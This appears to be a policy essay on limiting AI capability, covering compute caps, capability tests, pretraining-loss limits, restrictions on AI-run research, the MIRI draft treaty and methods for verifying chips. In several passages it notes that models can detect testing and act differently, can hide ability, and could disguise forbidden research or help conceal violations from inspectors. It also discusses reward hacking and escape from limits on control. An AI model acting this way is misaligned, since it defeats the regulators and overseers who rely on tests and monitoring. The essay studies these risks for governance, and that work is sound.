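*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that new evidence has already disproved these predictions or soon will, though it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market in 2035. Even if they are also right about forecasting and persuasion, a ceiling on those skills would not limit AI in programming or chemistry.

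### One system or many

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence if we count what groups of AIs can do together. Even if models stopped improving, their owners could keep adding copies. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AIs could grow about 25-fold a year.

A shortage of chips or electricity would hold back such a group of copies, since every copy uses both, but a shortage of text would not, because the copies need no further training. If a model could not form new concepts, all its copies would share that weakness, and a million of them might still be worse than a few good physicists at inventing a theory. But even if individual models hit a ceiling, their copies could together be superintelligent at work that large teams can divide and check.

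### How long would a stall last?

A single new idea might end a stall that affected both models and groups. Developers would have a strong reason to look for one, and they have already partly worked around the shortage of text.

A computing overhang would build up during the stall, as it would during a deliberate halt. If the stall lasted five years and chips improved 1.5-fold a year, the same money would buy 7.6 times as much computing power by the end. Anyone who then found the missing idea could immediately apply that extra computing power to it.

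Governments might also have trouble recognising a stall. Test scores level off when models stop improving, but also when the test has become too easy. Companies may also have better models that outsiders haven't seen.

Progress would not necessarily stop at a safe level either. AI might get stuck on scientific theories, which are hard to test, but keep getting better at breaking into computers, because it is easy to tell whether a break-in worked.

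The possibility that progress will stall is therefore a poor reason to do without rules. A ban on systems above a certain level of ability would do developers little harm if nobody could build such systems. Limits on chips are harder to justify this way, because they would restrict ordinary uses of AI even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

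## What could a legal limit on capability measure?

Inspectors cannot measure superintelligence directly, so a law meant to prevent it has to limit something that people can count or test. That could be the computing power behind a model, the model's abilities, or the research that leads to the next model. Each limit closes some of the four routes from AGI to superintelligence (scaling, new algorithms, collectives and recursive self-improvement) and leaves others open.

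### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these to count. A company knows how many chips it used and for how long, and a cluster that can train a leading model is expensive and hard to hide. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already use training compute to decide which developers need closer oversight, though neither law forbids training a larger model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers above that threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

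A legal limit could measure computation. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a starting limit of 10^27 operations on all the computation that goes into any output of an AI model, and would require developers to report their totals once they reach 10^25. A draft treaty from MIRI would set its ban much lower, at 10^24.

A cap on training would stop companies from gaining capability by training ever larger models, but it would not restrict the models they already have. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing power goes to running models, and a company that could not train a larger model could use more of its chips to run existing ones. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assume that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, the phase in which a model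 learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer.

### How better methods weaken a cap

Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed cap. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer who stays under a cap of C operations can do what would have taken C × g^t operations at the start. The cap has lost a factor of ten after

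t = log 10 / log g years

If methods improve threefold a year, the cap loses a factor of ten in about 2.1 years. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that takes about 1.3 years. If AI-run research then doubled the pace, methods would improve 36-fold a year, and the same loss would take under eight months.

Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve. To stay equally strict, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 within 6.3 years at the threefold rate, or 3.9 years at the sixfold rate. But a lower cap is easier to break because it takes fewer chips to exceed. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, 1,000 chips can complete 10^24 operations in a month. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms might require tighter limits, or make the amount of computation largely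 irrelevant.

The erosion may be somewhat slower than these rates suggest, because some methods help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Some of the measured progress may therefore have depended on training runs getting larger, which a cap would prevent. But Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, too short a time for growth in scale to distort the figures much.

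Anthropic has given the clearest evidence that this problem already exists. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those models fall below the threshold in SB 53 and used less than a tenth of what Aguirre's cap would allow. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post about what the figure means for international agreements.

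Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he also considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data. A cap on all the computing power a company uses for research would cover that work, which a cap on each training run misses, but inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

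Lower thresholds also affect more developers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in rules for large developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this is about one hundredth of the compute used for leading models and could burden smaller companies. Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is much narrower for most Claude models. Cost is also a weaker objection to a reporting duty than to a ban, since a small developer can report its compute and continue its work.

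### Inference compute

A limit on inference compute would restrict collectives, which a training cap leaves alone. Aguirre proposes a starting limit of 10^20 operations a second for an AI system, counting connected networks together. The company in the earlier example, which could run 580,000 copies of its AGI at 10 tokens a second each, would need only about an eighth of that. At the limit, it could run

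10^20 / (2 × 10^12 × 10) = 5 million copies

Aguirre's limit on total computation would also restrict how long a system could work on one result. A system running at full speed would reach the limit of 10^27 operations in about 116 days. But OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours for their proof about fluid flow.

These starting figures are therefore much too high to keep a company's AGIs from forming a very large collective. Aguirre regards them as adjustable and concedes that only a fairly low limit on compute would be likely to prevent a disruptive AGI. Holding the company to 1,000 copies would require a limit 5,000 times lower, at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, which about 50 modern chips could reach.

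Hardware could help enforce such limits. Aguirre suggests chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster, and chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Deciding what counts as one system is harder, because separate groups of agents can share notes through an ordinary website, as Anthropic's agents did when they formalised a theorem using three personal subscriptions. Better methods would also weaken an inference cap, because they let a smaller model do the same work.

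### Tests of ability

A capability threshold avoids the erosion problem because it applies to a model however the developer built it. AI companies already use such thresholds in their own safety rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. To test for this ability, evaluators can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

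But tests soon become too easy. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023 on which models matched people within a year. A regulator can't use a test that every new model passes to measure how far a model is above the threshold. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same problem with METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. If a law had banned models with a horizon above 24 hours, regulators couldn't have determined from this estimate whether the model was legal.

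Researchers can reduce this problem by combining many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts tests of different difficulty on one scale, so new tests can replace those that models have mastered. Even so, the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4, which would include a limit of 155. The law would also have to fix the number of attempts. If a model had an even chance of scoring below the limit on each independent attempt, a developer who could test it five times would have a 97% chance of at least one passing score.

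Uneven abilities make a single score misleading. A model that scores 95 in biology, 95 in programming and 20 in visual perception has an average of 70. It would be legal under a limit of 75, even though biology and programming might be the skills a government worries about. Separate limits for each dangerous skill would fix this, but regulators would have to identify every such skill in advance.

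Tests can also understate what a model can do. They show only what the testers managed to get out of it, and other people may later get more with better instructions or tools. Some models detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. A developer whose model is close to the limit has little reason to look hard for hidden ability. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

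Finally, evaluators can test a model only after it has been built. By then the developer has paid for it and wants to use it, and someone could steal it. Aguirre argues that building a system before deciding whether it is too dangerous is itself dangerous.

### Pretraining loss

Perplexity, the measure that Pachocki proposed for pacing, is available earlier. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree on common limits based partly on it, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity comes from the pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting new text:

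loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so the two fall together. On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

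A limit on pretraining loss, unlike a compute cap, does not weaken as pretraining methods improve, because better methods also lower the loss. But it does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to reason and complete tasks. The figures below, from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, compare OpenAI models by pretraining loss and by score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

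| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which was much more capable.

Companies could also make the loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan points out that customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so raising it costs a company almost nothing. To lower a broad capability score, a company would have to make its product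 worse or lie about it.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. In an automated audit of four Claude models from the same generation, the models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing when it was being tested.

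Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would do more good than harm. But they find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter AIs despite the limit.

### The research itself

A government could also limit the use of AI in AI research, which would directly block recursive self-improvement while leaving human researchers free to work. It might cap the share of research that AI leads, require a person to approve each experiment, or make a company wait before using a new model to build the next one.

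The effect of a cap on AI's share of research and development depends heavily on how that share is defined. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 but took part in more than 90% of it. Anthropic would therefore have met a 50% limit on work led by AI but exceeded a 50% limit on work involving AI.

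Exemptions cause similar problems. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, but exempts safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work counts as safety research, and that nobody outside can see whether it waits. Even in good faith, it is hard to separate safety research from research on more capable models, since a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could also help train a better model.

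Enforcement would therefore need evaluators with access to code, internal messages and experiment records. METR's study of Anthropic shows that such access is possible but limited. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the redactions partly because an account of what sped up the research could help others speed up theirs. A regulator might have to keep its best evidence secret for the same reason.

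Limits on algorithmic research would go further, because they would also cover work by people. A ban on publishing new methods would be easy to check, since publications are public. It would slow the spread of ideas to other companies and countries, but each company could keep using its own discoveries. A ban on the research itself would block the new-algorithms route and most of recursive self-improvement. It would also prevent the overhang of unused methods that Larsen and colleagues expect from a limit on loss alone.

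A ban on research is the hardest limit to monitor. Much of the work consists of ideas and small experiments, and a new kind of AI that needed very little computation to learn might be developed without any large experiment. A cap on compute for experiments would therefore restrict only some of this research. It would work best against methods that prove useful only in large runs, because researchers would struggle to discover them on a few chips.

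### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre would reserve the strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could control it. Courts could also order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

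Legislators could introduce liability faster than a full system of licences, and it would leave companies free to build a very capable chemistry program that acted only on request. It would discourage both autonomous AGIs and large teams of them. Its main difficulty is that a customer could turn a passive model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is also the weak point of Aguirre's Tool AI.

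Liability also deters only those who expect to lose from it. A company that expected AGI to earn trillions might accept the risk of a lawsuit, and no company could pay for a worldwide disaster. Aguirre therefore treats liability as a way to gain time until regulators can license dangerous systems, with the compute caps as a backstop.

### Limits compared by route

The table assumes that developers obey each limit and that regulators keep compute caps up to date.

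| What the rule limits | Scaling | New algorithms | Collectives | Recursive self-improvement | How inspectors would check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Closed | Open | Open | Slowed | Chip records and company reports |
| Inference compute | Open | Open | Closed if the cap is low | Slowed | Meters on chips |
| Measured capability | Closed if tests work | Closed if tests work | Closed only if evaluators test teams | Closed if tests work | Tests by outside evaluators |
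| Pretraining loss | Closed for pretraining | Closed for pretraining | Open | Slowed | A shared set of texts, with audits |
| Use of AI in AI research | Open | Slowed | Open | Closed | Evaluators inside companies |
| Publication of new methods | Open | Slowed | Open | Open | Public papers and code |
| Algorithmic research | Open | Closed | Open | Mostly closed | Access to code and experiments |
| Autonomy with generality and intelligence | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Safety evidence, audits and lawsuits |

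Only a capability threshold could block every route to superintelligence by itself, but it depends on tests that do not yet work well enough. Limits on chips are easier to check, but they don't restrict new algorithms. Workable governance would therefore probably combine compute caps on training and inference with capability tests and inspections of how companies use AI in research. The tests might still detect a model that exceeded the capability limit if a better method had let its developer stay under the compute cap.

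Kaplan would also combine measures, keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding broad capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Both describe ways to pace development. A hold would need the same measurements and a level at which development had to stop.

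### Would it be better to limit control and knowledge?

All these rules try to restrict how capable AI becomes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments should concentrate on what AI systems can act on and what they know. Control here means the actions open to a system through its permissions, tools and physical access. Knowledge means the relevant facts it can reach without experiments or break-ins. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, describes a system's competence, or real-world impact, with three terms:

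competence = IKC + KC + C

I, K and C stand for intelligence, knowledge and control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Intelligence covers new discoveries, knowledge covers known procedures, and control covers power that a system can use without understanding much. A highly intelligent system with no control would have no effect on the world.

Much of the conclusion is built into the formula, because every term contains control (C). The formula equals C × (1 + K + IK), so halving control always halves competence, while removing all the intelligence from a system with perfect knowledge lowers competence by only a third. Luuk offers the formula as a simple scheme and makes his recommendations conditional on it, but he has no measurements showing that real systems behave this way.

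Luuk also ran simulations in which an agent looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence is the probability β that the agent picks the best hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would help, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β) × r

With r at 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. However small r gets, the first agent can never be more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. Slow tests limit both agents. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

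The ceiling of nine depends on a human scientist's β, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.001, the ceiling would be about 1,000. The simulated agents also cannot invent quicker experiments, which is one of the main things a better scientist does.

Luuk's other main finding is that compulsory approvals slow intelligent agents most, because these agents waste little time otherwise. In a simulated digital setting, approvals cut the faster agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This advantage is a ratio, so it can shrink even when the gap in days stays the same. For example, if one agent needs 86 days and the other 10, and approvals add 32 days to each, the ratio falls to 2.8, but the faster agent still finishes 76 days sooner, in 42 days rather than 118.

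The argument is most convincing for physical science, where testing even a correct theory takes time. But Luuk accepts that in purely digital work a system can test ideas very quickly, and most AI research is digital. Governments could require human approval before an AI starts a training run, but that amounts to limiting the use of AI in AI research.

Luuk anticipates the reply that governments should limit intelligence as well. If AI improves very fast, he argues, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge would have time to work. This is a good argument against waiting for an emergency, but a cap on training takes effect before the system exists. His simulations support such a cap, since lower intelligence delayed progress in every scenario. Luuk also cites Bostrom's point that if one developer limits its system,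 another may build a more intelligent one. Limits on control have the same problem, because a rival can give its AI wider permissions.

Limits on control also have to withstand the systems they restrict. Luuk concedes that they would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that gave access to critical functions and a superintelligence could always find it. He doubts this, because an attacker would also have to exploit the flaw before anyone responded. But even today's models are good at finding flaws, as Anthropic's team of agents showed when it searched software projects. Limits on control are therefore more reliable for an AGI than for a superintelligence, so they are better used alongside a hold than in place of one.

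Limits on knowledge have a similar weakness. A developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data of a model that writes software, but a company that wants AI to improve AI has to give it the knowledge to do so. Both kinds of limit also make products less useful. Luuk expects companies to want AI that can do more on its own, and to gradually weaken the approval steps that slow it down.

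## What would an international agreement have to contain, and could it be verified?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) puts the number of signatories at over 133,000 and notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. The statement does not object to AGI, so holding capability near that level would be compatible with it. But it doesn't explain how governments would enforce a ban, or who would decide whether the two conditions had been met.

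*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written at MIRI, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but they saw no political will to do so.

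### Training limits in the MIRI draft

The draft limits training by the number of operations it takes.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The main limit is below today's frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows, and by then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The draft would therefore stop development short of AGI, which Scher and colleagues intend because an AGI could automate AI research. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train them much further.

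The group would rather limit capability directly, but it chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It set the limit low to leave some room for better methods.

A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if the partly trained model showed worrying abilities. Work on self-driving cars or medical technology could get an exemption.

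The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and each would have a veto. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Chips, research and inspections

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a registered and monitored facility, though they could still use the chips remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

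Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. It also fits the training limits. If each chip performed 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is optimistic, an unregistered cluster would reach the banned level after

10^24 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years. It would reach 10^22 operations in about a week.

The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea but consider this one necessary, because without it, better methods would make the training limits less and less effective until inspectors had to monitor even home computers.

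To check compliance, governments could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is feasible for the leading companies, which employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

Under the draft, any country could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such veto, although nobody has yet used its surprise inspections. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both powers all of the technical body's information and forbidding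 them to interfere with each other's satellites.

### How the treaty would begin and end

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages. In the first, the United States and China would make a joint declaration and begin to track chips. In the second, they would set up secure communication channels, tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and try out inspections, and in the fourth the full treaty would take effect. The last two stages are to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it safely.

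The draft therefore amounts to a pause that could last decades. Its supporters might lift the pause once research on controlling AI had succeeded for many years, experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a single internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first.

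The treaty's articles include none of these conditions. The treaty has unlimited duration and its council can amend it by consensus, so the United States and China could lift the ban together without meeting any of the conditions. A treaty that followed the Statement on Superintelligence would need to name a body to judge the scientific consensus and specify a way to measure public support.

A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment first. The draft also permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

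### An agency that supervises superintelligence

A less restrictive agreement would let companies build superintelligence under supervision. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests. The authority could also restrict how widely a company used its system. Projects below the threshold would not need a licence.

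OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could also agree to limit how much capability grows each year. A limit of zero would hold capability at its current level, but OpenAI did not propose that. It argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and the number of developers is growing.

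The objection has some force against the MIRI draft, which would monitor where researchers work. But OpenAI's agency would need much of the same machinery, since it would have to find every project above a threshold before it could inspect them all. Its inspectors would also have a harder job, because they would have to judge whether a system was safe, while inspectors under the MIRI draft would mostly have to establish whether a banned training run was taking place.

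### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to bring every new AI chip under monitoring, find existing chips that their owners have hidden, and make sure that monitored chips are used within the rules.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Governments already control exports of AI chips, but they would have to build an international register that includes China's growing chip industry.

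Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located only large facilities, which house about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

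Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. But even 1,000 H100s can complete 10^24 operations in about a month, so a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably could soon exceed the MIRI draft's training limit.

For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. If governments tracked all new chips, the stock of hidden chips could not grow, and most of it would wear out or become obsolete within several years. The early years of a treaty would therefore be the most dangerous, unless better methods made old chips more useful.

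### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it is doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that a cluster answering users' requests doesn't have. Three studies from 2026 tested whether inspectors could detect training without seeing a company's code or data.

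Rahman and Tajdari used sensors that Nvidia chips already contain (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

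| Study | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data | At least 96% detected | At least 87% detected over a day |

Each method has a different weakness. A chip's owner could falsify the readings from its sensors unless new hardware prevented this. A separate probe avoids that problem, but inspectors would need physical access to the chips. A meter for the whole building is much more practical, but nobody has yet tested it on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm.

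The 96% figure for the simulated meter comes with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute reading. At 288 readings a day, a compliant data centre would trigger about three false alarms daily. Combining a day's readings reduces the rate to 0.1% per day-long check and still catches most disguised runs. In small experiments, disguising a run roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed to train a model equally well.

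The evidence so far suggests that inspectors could detect most large training runs on chips they had already found. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more from extra thinking time and as the two kinds of work become more alike.

### Checks inside the chip

Besides enforcing licences, future chips could verify their location and report what they are running. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then modify existing chips within one or two years, if governments were already tracking those chips. The most ambitious designs, which would let a chip prove that it had not performed certain operations, were still at an early stage in 2026.

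Researchers are also looking for measurements that work on equipment that inspectors don't trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tested whether delays in a chip's calculations and memory could reveal how heavily someone was using it, even if inspectors trusted neither the chip nor the computer controlling it. The delays did reveal patterns of use, but those patterns are far from enough to identify a banned experiment.

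Until better hardware exists, the MIRI draft relies on on-site inspectors, cameras, and rerunning some of a company's declared computations to check that the results match. If these are not enough, the owner has to turn the chips off. This would be expensive, but it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a chip has no power than to confirm what it is computing.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

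*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at exposing secret projects, and automated review of code and AI use to work best in companies that inspectors already know about.

Many of these methods have precedents. Resident inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

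AI research is harder to detect than a nuclear programme, however, because it leaves few physical traces apart from chips. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. Researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and these are easier to detect.

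### Why a hold at AGI needs more checking

Under a ban on large training runs, inspectors mainly have to find out whether a cluster is training a model. If a treaty permitted AGI, millions of AGIs might be running legally on the same kinds of chips, and inspectors would also need to know what those AGIs were working on. Writing a sales report and designing a better training method would both be inference, and inspectors could not distinguish them by measuring power use.

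Scher and colleagues accept that checking inference is much harder than checking training. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not clearly capable enough at research for this difficulty to matter much. METR found that AI has since helped nearly double Anthropic's rate of progress, which suggests that the difficulty now matters even for models below AGI. A treaty signed in late 2026 would therefore need some checks on inference even if it froze AI at its present level.

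Software could scan everything that models receive and write, and flag forbidden research. AI companies already look for some kinds of misuse this way. But users or the AIs themselves might disguise the work, and a company would have to prove to foreign inspectors that its software covered every chip. Another option is to let chips run only approved models that cannot do AI research. That could work for models below AGI, but it would probably exclude AGI, because AGI would be able to do AI research.

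Hidden chips would also be more dangerous. In the earlier example, each copy of an AGI used 2 × 10^13 operations a second. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered could run

(16 × 4 × 10^14) / (2 × 10^13) = 320 copies

This estimate is high, because a model with a trillion parameters would fill most of the chips' memory even at one byte each, and many models are larger. But a few hundred artificial researchers might make real progress on ideas that need only small experiments, while the same chips would take years to exceed the limit on training.

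Whistleblowers would also become less useful, because fewer people would know about a secret project if AGIs did most of the work. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87% with 200 people, but less than 10% with ten. Scher likewise argues that AI research, which now needs both experts and chips, may need only chips once AI can do the research.

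AGIs could also make inspections easier. An AI could review a company's code and report only whether the company broke the rules, without revealing trade secrets to a rival country. Constantly monitoring AIs also raises fewer moral and legal objections than constantly monitoring people. But inspectors would need confidence that the AI reviewers were not helping to hide violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that checks that withstand highly capable AIs may be very difficult to build.

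### Changing the draft to allow AGI

To permit AGI but forbid superintelligence, negotiators would first have to replace the ban on training above 10^24 operations. No known amount of compute separates the two, so the agreement would need a limit on measured capability, with a higher compute cap as a backstop. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body test partly trained models and pause a run. Inspectors could use the same power to stop training as a model approached the capability limit, but the tests would have to be far better than today's.

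The treaty would also have to replace the draft's definition of superintelligence, which is an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and DeepMind's definition is no more practical. The treaty would instead need to list lesser abilities that signal danger, such as doing AI research without human help, though some AGIs might already have them.

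The treaty would also have to limit inference. If it allowed each company 1,000 copies of the AGI in the example, four unregistered clusters of 16 H100s each could together run more than that. Lowering the registration threshold would not solve this, because half of one H100 could supply the operations for ten copies, if the model fitted in the chip's memory. Governments that tried to control unregistered copies through chips alone would end up monitoring individual graphics cards.

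Controlling the AGI itself would be more practical. The treaty could require companies to keep their model files in monitored data centres and forbid them to publish the files. Customers could still use the AGI over the internet. But Scher doubts that company security could withstand a determined attack by a powerful state, and a single stolen copy would be enough to defeat these controls.

The research ban would have to cover work by AIs as well as by people. Companies would need permission for any use of AGIs in AI research, and inspectors would have to review that work continuously.

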